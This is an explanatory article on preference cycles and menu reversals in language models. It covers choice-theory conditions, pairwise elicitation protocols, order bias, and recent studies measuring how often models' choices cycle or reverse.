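# Preference cycles in language models: incoherence or different options?

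## What counts as a preference cycle, a menu and an option

Researchers increasingly treat a language model's picks from lists of options as evidence of its preferences, much as economists treat a shopper's purchases. Rational choice theory sets conditions on how picks from different lists should fit together, and language models sometimes violate them. A model may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, or its pick may change when someone adds or removes a third option that it picks in neither case. These patterns show that the model lacks coherent preferences only under certain assumptions about what the options were and what a single answer reveals.

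Suppose a user wants help choosing a hotel. Ash is the cheapest, Birch the quietest and Cedar the nearest to the station. The user lists two hotels at a time, each time in a new conversation, and the model chooses Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar and Cedar over Ash. The user then lists all three, and the model chooses Ash. No ranking from best to worst fits the three pairwise choices. The last two choices also conflict, because the model chooses Ash from the full list but Cedar over Ash when Birch is missing.

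An *option* is something the chooser can pick, and a *menu* is the set of options in one choice, so the hotel case has four menus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a *choice function* C as a function that takes each menu and returns the options the chooser has not ruled out, of which there must be at least one. If C({Ash, Birch}) = {Ash, Birch}, the chooser would accept either hotel.

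Preferences are comparisons, and getting from them to choices takes a further step. A ≽ B means that the chooser considers A at least as good as B. A *strict preference*, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. *Indifference*, A ∼ B, means that both hold. *Transitivity* requires that if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers A to C. When ≽ is transitive and covers every pair, the chooser has a ranking, perhaps with ties, and if the set of options is finite, we can assign each option X a number u(X), with higher numbers for better-ranked options. A *preference cycle*, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, rules this out because no three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

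In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that helps select military targets. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would damage an ally's tanks, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A morally worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, with a sensible justification each time. The three verdicts cannot all come from ranking the targets on a single scale of wrongness, however good the justifications are.

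### Cycles and reversals

Transitivity constrains preferences. Two further conditions constrain the choice function directly, by comparing a menu with a larger menu that contains it.

*Contraction consistency*, which the economist Amartya Sen labelled property alpha, requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. In symbols, if menu S is part of menu T, then every member of C(T) that lies in S is also in C(S). *Expansion consistency*, Sen's property beta, requires that if two options tie for best on a menu and more options are added, either both are still among the best or neither is. For example, if two restaurants tie for best and the diners then find they can reach two more, the original pair must both remain among the best or both drop out. *Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) calls beta "binary expansion consistency", because a third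 condition, gamma, is also known as "expansion consistency". Under weak assumptions about which menus the function covers, alpha and beta both hold exactly when the chooser always takes the best options in some transitive ranking.

Most experiments on language models use a *forced choice*, a prompt that makes the model name one of the listed options, with no way to decline or declare a tie. If each menu yields exactly one pick, beta holds trivially, because it applies only when two options are chosen from the same menu, so only alpha can be violated. A *menu reversal* is the simplest violation of alpha, in which the chooser picks A when A, B and C are on offer, but B when only A and B are.

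Cycles and reversals are different failures, as four possible sets of answers about the hotels make plain.

| Ash or Birch | Birch or Cedar | Cedar or Ash | All three | Cycle? | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Birch | Ash | Ash | no | no |
| Ash | Birch | Ash | Birch | no | yes |
| Ash | Birch | Cedar | not asked | yes | no |
| Ash | Birch | Cedar | Ash | yes | yes |

In the second row, the pairwise answers rank Ash first, Birch second and Cedar last, but the model picks Birch from the full menu, which is a reversal without a cycle. The third row has a cycle and no reversal, but only because nobody asked the model to choose among all three hotels. Any choice would break alpha, because each hotel loses to one of the others in a pair (Ash to Cedar, Birch to Ash, Cedar to Birch). So an experiment that uses only pairs can find cycles but never a reversal, while one that adds the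 full menu will also find a reversal wherever there is a strict cycle.

### From token probabilities to a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token i, and the temperature τ sets how spread out the probabilities are. If the answer must be the letter A or the letter B, and A's logit is 0.4 higher, then at temperature 1 the model gives A a probability of about 60% and B about 40%. Greedy output always takes the likelier token, so it would be A every time. Sampled output is drawn at random according to these probabilities, so it would be B in about four trials out of ten. A's *win rate*, the share of repeated trials in which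 it beats the alternative, would then be about 60%. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, set the temperature to zero. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set it to 1. They recorded the logits directly when a developer had published the model's weights, and otherwise mostly asked the same question many times. They also ran each question in a separate session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

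Buchanan and Foster point out that the scores within a single prompt always form a ranking because they are numbers. Intransitivity can therefore appear only between prompts, when a model's scores for one menu don't match its scores for another. The probabilities must also be lopsided enough to count as a preference. Wasson and colleagues test two cut-offs, which require at least half or at least nine tenths of the choices on each pair to follow a fixed order. They add that reading a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption, because the token comes before any written reasoning, and models that elaborate before they answer sometimes reach a different conclusion.

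### Two rules with one name

The phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" stands for at least two rules, and the literature on language models uses both. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, set them side by side. The economist Kenneth Arrow's rule is about *which* option the chooser picks. If the pick from a large menu is also on a smaller one, it must be the pick there too. For a chooser that always picks exactly one option, this is the same as alpha. The psychologist Duncan Luce's rule is about probabilities. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the menu:

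$$\frac{p(a,\{a,b\})}{p(b,\{a,b\})} = \frac{p(a,T)}{p(b,T)}$$

where p(a, T) is the probability of choosing a from menu T.

A model can break Luce's rule without changing its most frequent pick. For example, it might pick Ash over Birch 90% of the time, but pick Ash 60%, Birch 30% and Cedar 10% of the time when Cedar is added. The odds of Ash against Birch fall from 9 to 2, but Ash is still the most frequent pick. A model can also follow Luce's rule and still appear to reverse its preference. Suppose it picks Ash 60% and Birch 40% of the time from the pair, and Ash 48%, Birch 32% and Cedar 20% of the time from the three, so that the odds of Ash against Birch are 1.5 both times. If an experimenter samples each menu once, there is about a 19% chance (0.48 × 0.40) that the model will pick Ash from the three and Birch from the pair. The opposite flip is equally likely (0.32 × 0.60). The two flips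 are always equally likely when the odds are constant, so an excess of flips in one direction is evidence that the odds changed.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that Luce's rule, in a form that allows for zero probabilities, holds if and only if the set of options with a positive chance of selection obeys Arrow's rule and the random choice among those options follows the ordinary law of conditional probability. The first condition is almost trivial for a language model that samples its answers. Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so every option on the menu has a positive chance of selection, and a set that always contains the whole menu cannot violate Arrow's rule. Such a model can therefore violate Luce's rule only by failing the second condition.

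So a report that models "violate independence of irrelevant alternatives" may have nothing to do with menu reversals. Buchanan and Foster, for example, tested Luce's rule. They offered twelve models a choice between two investment portfolios, then added a third that was worse than both on return and on risk. Their index, which is 1 when the odds between the original two stay the same, ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. No model scored below 0.857 for transitivity, which was also measured from 0 to 1. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. Zhao and colleagues use the name for another test, in which a model ranks a whole list and must keep the original items in the same relative order when new ones are added.

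### Identical and equivalent options

All these conditions compare how a chooser treats an option in one menu with how it treats "the same" option in another. "The same" can mean identical or equivalent. *Identical options* are one option met twice, like a £10 note that someone puts in a drawer and takes out the next day. *Equivalent options* are distinct options that the chooser has no grounds for ranking, like two £10 notes with different serial numbers to a shopper. Equivalent options need not look alike. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) describes a user who needs something against the rain and is indifferent between an umbrella and a raincoat, but prefers either to a jacket. An assistant that ranks the raincoat first will recommend it every time, and so display a preference that the user does not have.

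Language models can do this even with identical options. Buchanan and Foster listed a single portfolio twice, once as option A and once as option B. A chooser that considered only the portfolio would give each letter half the probability. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close, scoring 0.836 on an index where 1 is an even split. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000, meaning that virtually all of the probability went to one letter. An investor gets the same portfolio either way, but how we interpret the result depends on what counts as the option. If the option was the portfolio, the model treated one thing as two. But one could also describe the option as "the portfolio in first place", in which case the list did contain two options. *Option individuation* is the rule for deciding whether two things on offer count as one option or two.

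For most purposes, equivalent options serve as well as identical ones. If Ash in one menu is equivalent but not identical to Ash in another, a preference for the first over Birch should carry over to the second. This assumes that if A′ ∼ A and A ≻ B, then A′ ≻ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a familiar problem with principles of this kind. Take a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbour and so is indifferent between the two, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Differences too small to matter individually can matter when they add up. This is not a problem for banknotes, but it could be for two prompts that differ in many small ways.

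### What a reversal refutes

Suppose, then, that a model picks A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B}. To get from there to a contradiction takes three premises:

1. The chooser has one consistent ranking.
2. Each choice reveals a strict preference in that ranking.
3. The option named alike in both menus is identical, or at least equivalent, in both. (This is the *sameness premise*.)

By premise 2, the first choice shows that the model strictly prefers A to B, and the second shows that it strictly prefers B to A. By premise 3, these preferences are about the same two things. A consistent ranking cannot contain both, which contradicts premise 1. The argument for cycles is the same, except that it needs transitivity to make the three preferences conflict. Both arguments show that at least one premise is false, but not which one, and a different premise is false on each of the three main readings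 of the evidence.

On the first reading, the model is incoherent, and premise 1 is the one to drop. The options were the same and the choices did express the model's preferences, but those preferences are inconsistent. A chooser with such preferences may also be open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it started with, but less money.

A second reading drops premise 2. A forced choice produces a winner even when the model has no preference. Karnysheva and colleagues allow four results when they query a model about a pair: one option, the other, a tie, or an invalid answer. A forced choice doesn't allow a tie. If three options are equivalent and the model chooses within each pair as if by a fair coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive even though the model has no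 strict preference among the options.

A related proposal is that the model's answers come from several rankings rather than one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) illustrates this with two rankings, A, B, C and B, C, A. If the model compares A and B using the first ranking and C and A using the second, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Strictly, this proposal also denies premise 1, because it says there is no *one* ranking. But it is still quite different from calling the model incoherent, since each ranking is transitive and the cycle arises only when someone pools answers from different rankings.

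The third reading drops the sameness premise. It holds that what had the same name in two menus was neither the same option nor one just as good. Sen and the philosopher John Broome supplied the best-known human examples. A smaller one appears in an online post, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, which starts with a choice between two bets. Bet A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Bet B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. By the post's estimate, B has a little under a one in four chance of winning, so it is worth less than £7.50 and A is the better choice. Now add bet C, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. Nobody would write down that equation at random, so it is probably true. If it is, both B and C win and B pays more, so B is the sensible choice from the menu of three.

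One commenter replied that no rule has been broken, because the extra bet gave the chooser new knowledge and the preferences obey the axiom at any fixed state of knowledge. The post's author answered that nobody can physically offer a chooser a menu without giving away some information, so the axiom will fail for any real process of offering. Theorists have defended alpha and beta in general the same way, saying they were only meant for changes of menu that leave the chooser's information about the options unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* records this defence but questions how far it goes, because it is unclear how anyone could tell which changes count without relying on criteria like alpha.

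## How pairwise and multi-option preferences are elicited from language models

Models trained to stay neutral often hedge when asked directly what they prefer. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences between films, defends forced choices as a way around the hedging. But a hedge may be the accurate answer, and a forced choice turns it into a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of naming an option. When the prompt asked for preferences directly, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The experimenters then excluded the neutral answers because a ranking full of ties was no use for their comparison.

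### The pairwise protocol

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a protocol that later studies have borrowed. It goes as follows.

1. **Outcomes.** The team assembled 500 short statements about the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. **Pairs.** 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the team queried only about 9,000. They started with random pairs, then kept adding pairs that looked close in value and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons.
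3. **Forced choice.** The prompt presents the two statements as observations about the world, labels them A and B, and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model must reply with one letter.
4. **Repetition.** The model answers ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, at temperature 1. The team then works out each outcome's win rate over the 20 answers.
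5. **Fitting.** The team looks for a set of utilities that comes as close as possible to reproducing the win rates.
6. **Checks.** They test how well the utilities predict the winner in randomly chosen pairs that they kept out of the fitting, and estimate the probability that a random triad (three outcomes, compared pair by pair) forms a cycle.

For the fitting they use a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

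$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Other studies use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option a single score β:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_x-\beta_y)}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted the winner in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the protocol, set 85% accuracy on this check as the threshold for relying on a set of utilities. The check measures only whether the utilities predict the winner, not how close the predicted win rate is to the real one.

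### A worked example

In the three-hotel example, now with 20 answers per pair, Ash beats Birch in 15 answers and Birch beats Cedar in 15. Each win rate is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain in the Bradley–Terry model, so Ash should beat Cedar at odds of 9 to 1, or in 18 of 20 answers. If it does, scores of 2.20 for Ash, 1.10 for Birch and 0 for Cedar fit the data perfectly. A Thurstonian model with equal variances would predict a 91% win rate for Ash over Cedar instead of 90%, a difference too small to notice in 20 answers.

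Now suppose Cedar beats Ash in 15 of 20 answers. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three hotels the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the language model had no preferences. The Thurstonian model can get somewhat closer to the observed win rates by giving the hotels different variances. But it can't put all three win rates in the cycle above 50%, because each hotel would need a higher mean than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle.

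Researchers can compute the probability of a cycle in two ways, and the choice matters. One is to take the majority winner of each pair. The first triad then has no cycle and the second has one. The other is to ask how likely it is that three single answers, one per pair, form a cycle in either direction:

- first triad: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11
- second triad: 0.75³ + 0.25³ ≈ 0.44

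If the experimenter asks about each pair only once, even a model whose win rates fit one ranking perfectly can produce a cycle about one time in nine. Cycle rates are not comparable between studies that count cycles differently.

### What the win rate pools

A win rate of 15 out of 20 for Ash combines ten answers with Ash listed first and ten with Ash listed second. Averaging them treats Ash as the same option whether it is listed first or second, and whether it is labelled A or B. Because the first outcome in this prompt is always labelled A, we can't tell from the answers whether a biased model favours the position or the letter.

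*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses an algorithm that varies the letter labels and the order of the items separately. For each pair, it draws two letters at random from the whole alphabet, runs both orders with several wordings of the prompt, and adds up the wins. As written, the algorithm appears to keep each item's letter the same when the order flips. If so, a bias towards one letter helps the same item in both orders. Because the letters are random, this shouldn't favour any item in the long run, but it adds noise to individual pairs, and enough noise can make a triad cyclic.

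Mazeika and colleagues tested whether such details matter by refitting the utilities after changing them. They used seven languages, changed the punctuation, added typos, reworded the question, swapped A and B for labels such as Red and Blue, and put the question after long extracts from software engineering tasks. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across the versions. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on the wording, but weaker evidence about individual choices, because outcomes close in value can swap places while the overall correlation stays high. Those outcomes are also the most likely to produce cycles and reversals.

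The word "implied" also means that the model compares the states of the world that the statements suggest, which depend on what it already assumes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, noting that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may see little value in the observation that it has been. They raise this as a problem for comparing one model with another, but it would also affect a single model if the second statement in a pair changed how the model understood the first.

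### Larger menus, lists and scores

The common methods differ in what they allow a researcher to see.

| Method | Ties? | Cycles? | Menu reversals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | no | yes | no |
| Pick one of three or more, and one from each pair | no | yes | yes |
| Rank a whole list | no | only between lists | only between lists |
| Score each item separately | yes | no | no |
| Build a ranking with ties from pairs | yes | not in the final ranking | not in the final ranking |

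In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room, in pairs and in threes, showing each set of three in all six orders. With colours from the third of four groups sorted by quality, GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 almost always chose the second colour in a pair and the middle one of three. It would pick Y when shown X and then Y, but X when shown Y, X and Z in that order. An experimenter who tried only those two orders would conclude that adding Z had reversed the model's preference, while one who averaged over every order would find only ties. Averaging assumes that a colour in the middle of three is the same option as that colour in a pair, where there is no middle.

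**Ranking a list.** The model puts all the options in order in one answer. A single ranking is transitive by construction, so inconsistencies appear only between rankings. Comparing rankings assumes that an item remains the same option when the items around it change. Karnysheva and colleagues review several practical problems: models give different rankings when the items arrive in a different order, and they sometimes leave items out, repeat them or invent new ones.

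When researchers **score items separately**, the model rates one item at a time, or the researchers derive a score from its token probabilities. Each item gets one number, so the scores can't form cycles, and the model never sees a menu, so there can't be reversals either. The method guarantees this result because it assumes that an option stays the same whatever else is on offer, which contradicts the third reading. A coarse scale also creates ties. If a model gives six hotels whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, at least two must get the same score, even if the model would choose one over the other.

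**Building a ranking with ties.** Karnysheva and colleagues ask about each pair in both orders and allow the model to declare a tie. If it picks one option in one order and the other option in the other, they record indifference. They then clean up the results in one of two ways. *Pairwise-Score* gives each option a point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie, and ranks the options by their totals. *Pairwise-SCC* draws an arrow from x to y whenever x is at least as good as y, and treats options as tied if one can follow the arrows from each to the other and back. (SCC stands for "strongly connected component", the name for such a group.)

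Suppose a fourth hotel, Dogwood, joins the list. The model's answers follow the order Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, except that it picks Dogwood over Ash. Pairwise-Score gives Ash and Birch two points each and Cedar and Dogwood one each. Pairwise-SCC ranks all four as tied, because the model's picks form a cycle from Ash to Birch to Cedar to Dogwood and back to Ash. Both results are transitive, which is useful to a company that wants its assistant to behave predictably, but they are less useful as evidence about the model. Offered only Ash and Dogwood, an assistant built on Pairwise-Score would recommend Ash, even though the model picked Dogwood.

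### Task preferences in system cards

Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on *stated preferences*, in which the model is asked which outcome it prefers and its answer has no consequences. Developers have been more interested in which tasks a model would choose to do. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the report on testing published with a model) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 chose between pairs of tasks. Anthropic converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being chosen over the other option. Opting out was one of the tasks and served as the zero point, so the ratings show which tasks the model ranks below doing nothing, but there was no option to rate two tasks as equal.

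Anthropic continued to report task preferences in its cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the cards cover only the Claude family and only five dimensions (harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency). Their study covers 20 models from ten providers. Each model names its choice on the first line of its answer and must then do the task, such as answering a Quora question or starting a piece of professional work. They cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, without telling the model beforehand. They compare the design to economics experiments in which people receive what they pick, though the comparison holds only if it makes some difference to a model which task it does.

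Results about kinds of task also pool many options. Wang and colleagues sorted 200 questions into ten categories and compared questions only across categories. "Relationship advice" may therefore stand for one question in one comparison and a different question in the next, so the categories could form a cycle even if the questions did not. They measured coherence mainly by looking for cycles among individual questions.

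### Order bias as indifference

Instead of averaging over the two orders, Wang and colleagues randomise the order and add a term α to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first option chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_{\text{first}}-\beta_{\text{second}}+\alpha)}}$$

A positive α favours the option listed first, and a negative α favours the one listed second. These are some of their estimates, in Elo points.

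| Model | Quora questions | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 | +964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −71 | +410 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | +196 |
| GPT 5.2 | +17 | −71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | +16 |

Llama 3.3 70B has a bias of 964 points towards the first option, which means it favours the first of two equally good tasks by 257 to 1. The bias tends to be smaller in models that reason before answering. For models that always or sometimes reason, its average size, ignoring direction, was 94 points on questions and 101 on professional tasks. For the other models, it was 230 on questions and 417 on professional tasks.

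Mazeika and colleagues argue that order bias is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie, much as a person who doesn't mind either way might always tick the first box. They found that when GPT-4o has no clear favourite, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it says "A" in both orders, but if the sum is $1,000 or $10,000, it picks the same option in both orders. Across many models, the fitted utilities also predict held-out choices much better when the team averages over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50% win rate for each outcome. Similarly, in Buchanan and Foster's investment experiments, position affected choices mostly when the two portfolios were close in utility.

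However, a small bias towards one position could produce all of this even if the model is not indifferent. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the model always picks the first option, which looks like indifference even though it prefers b. A higher temperature adds random noise. With noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the model picks b 87.5% of the time when b comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. Yin and colleagues call such a preference *fragile*.

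They then looked for fragile preferences in real models. In the colour experiment, they tested three models on four groups of colours. At temperature 0, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations. At temperature 1, they showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve. In the résumé experiment, one résumé was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival despite the apparent tie. So at least some order bias hides a preference, and a model that chooses by position will sometimes pick the option it otherwise ranks lower.

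This undermines the argument from better predictions, because averaging over both orders cancels a push toward one letter as well as a habit of answering "A" when indifferent. It is a smaller problem for the utilities themselves. Mazeika and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so a fragile preference like the one in the example would show up as a win rate of about 62.5%. They would miss it only if the push were strong enough to make the model give the same letter all 20 times.

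The direction of the bias also varies, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first option when both were good and a later one when both were poor. Wang and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards the second option on questions and the first on professional tasks. A model might use different default answers in different settings, but if so, consistently choosing one letter within a setting is weaker evidence of what that letter means.

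Even if "always A" means that the model has no preference, the options need not be equally good. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish indifference from a *preferential gap*, where the chooser hasn't ranked two outcomes. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, then $3,100 should beat the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, a gap would be the better description. The sums of $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a gap.

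Wang and colleagues count cycles from the raw choices, without removing order bias, because they consider intransitive choices incoherent whether they come from position or from inconsistent utilities. Suppose a model always picks the first of two hotels, and the experimenter randomises the order and asks about each pair once. The model's choices between hotels will then be random, so a quarter of all triads will be cyclic, and Wang and colleagues would count each cycle as incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues would average over the orders, find a 50% win rate in every pair and conclude that the model is indifferent. If a hotel listed first and the same hotel listed second are different options, the model consistently prefers whichever hotel is listed first.

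## How often models' choices cycle or reverse

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, were less likely to have cyclic preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes. They took this as a sign that coherent values emerge with scale. Later experiments support part of this claim, but their results depend heavily on what counts as an inconsistency.

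### Cycles in pairwise choices

Wang and colleagues looked for the same trend in models that had to do the task they chose. They split their 200 Quora questions into 20 groups of ten and asked each of 20 models about every pair within a group, which gives 2,400 triads per model. Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The correlation between a model's index score and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. Replacing the index with each of six other measures, including release date, gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82.

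Position bias accounts for some of this. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose bias was 200 Elo points or more, which is enough for one position to win about 76% of the time between equally good options. On questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the 14 remaining models. On professional tasks, it was only −0.25 among 13 models (p = 0.42). They suggest that weak models with a strong bias may have inflated the trend on professional tasks. However, the result for those tasks is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35. The filter also removed four of the six least capable models, and the narrower range of capability makes a trend harder to detect. Capability and coherence may still be linked on professional tasks, but these 13 models provide little evidence of it.

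Even on questions, at least part of the fall in cycles among more capable models may come from their choosing more decisively, rather than from their preferences being better ordered. The models answered at temperature 1 and saw each pair once, so a single unlikely answer could make a triad cyclic. Suppose three questions are evenly spaced in a single ranking. If each beats the one below it 60% of the time, single answers will form a cycle in 22% of trials. With the same ranking but a 90% win rate, the figure drops to 2%. Wang and colleagues did find that more capable models had stronger preferences, with win probabilities further from 50% (r = 0.51). However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models and nearly always found more inconsistency than noise around a single ranking would produce.

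Wasson and colleagues set a stricter test, which a model passes only if a whole set of its choices fits one ranking. Five models judged which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, so each set of acts contained 21 pairs and 35 triads. There were six sets of acts, ranging from more to less severe violations, and each model saw every set in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the 60, the model's more likely answers fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12. When every pair had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time, only 8 of the 60 passed, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

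A failure rate of 40% is less serious than it sounds, because a set fails if even one of its 35 triads is cyclic. A model that chose at random within each pair would pass only about one set in 400. The effect of order is more troubling, since swapping which act came first changed the model's ranking or its pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven acts in one order and sixth worst in the other.

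Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets. After averaging, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. So a study that averages over orders and wordings can report transitive preferences that the model never shows in any one setting. The fifth model, Llama 4, still had 11 cyclic triads out of 35 after averaging, while coin tosses would give between 8 and 9 on average.

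Choices between investments produced fewer cycles. Buchanan and Foster counted a triad only if the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and recorded a violation if the third comparison contradicted that chain. After they cancelled out position bias, four of their twelve models had no violations and seven had violations in less than 5% of chains. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had violations in 14.3% of chains according to their table, although their text gives the highest rate of any model as 4.3%.

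These rates can't be compared directly because random choice would produce a different rate in each study. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triads by Wang and colleagues' count, produce a violation in 50% of chains by Buchanan and Foster's, and fail more than 99% of Wasson and colleagues' sets. Some studies also classify the same behaviour differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, the requirement that the chooser can compare any two options, rather than of transitivity.

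### The ladder experiment

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Mazeika and colleagues. It argues that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A⁺ to B, where A⁺ has more of whatever makes A attractive.

They built their test from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, leaving out those with no suitable property to vary, such as sums of money (which differ only in quantity) and policies that either happen or don't. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each remaining outcome into a "ladder" of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. In one ladder, the middle statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes, and the steps range from a faint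 flicker of contentment for ten minutes to feeling happier than ever before.

People reviewed the ladders and revised 35 of them. GPT-5.5 then checked all 146 in three ways: it chose between every two steps of a ladder, put all seven steps in order, and judged whether each step changed only the intended property. A hundred ladders remained after these checks. The last check was lenient, because only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright and it did not exclude the 115 with inconclusive results. At least 91 of the final hundred therefore have a step that may change something besides the intended property.

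The main experiment compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other categories. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order, all at temperature 0. For each ladder and fixed statement, this gave a curve of seven win rates, which should rise or stay level from the bottom step to the top. Ajayi and colleagues call such a curve monotone, and a single dip disqualifies it. Every model produced 3,000 curves. The experiment covered 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two.

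The models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. But on average only 59.5% of the curves were monotone, and the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models understand the order of the steps but don't apply it consistently when they compare the steps with something else.

The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% comes partly from scoring. The first figure is a share of single answers, while the second is a share of whole curves, and a curve fails if any of its six steps goes in the wrong direction. If we score the ladders the same way, the models answered all 42 questions about a ladder correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% of curves that were monotone for the 15 configurations that took both tests. This removes most of the apparent gap, but it doesn't show that the models did worse within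 ladders, because getting 42 answers right is harder than getting six steps right. If each failed curve had just one dip, fewer than 7% of all steps would go in the wrong direction.

### What a dip in the curve shows

*Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides about the experiment from the researchers' own group, MINT Lab, describes a dip in win rate as a preference cycle. In its example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chooses between ten minutes of human happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model's win rate for happiness fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7. Its preferences form a cycle if it prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4.

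But a dip in the curve creates a cycle only if the win rate falls from above 0.5 to below it, because only then does the model usually choose the alligator over the better step and the worse step over the alligator. Suppose happiness's win rate against the alligator is 0.95 at step 3 and 0.90 at step 4. The model still usually chooses happiness at both steps, so the ranking by majority choice is step 4, step 3, alligator, with no cycle.

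The smaller dip does violate a stricter condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as either of those wins occurs. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, so a real dip from 0.95 to 0.90 counts against using it to describe the language model's choices, but doesn't show that the language model would trade in a circle.

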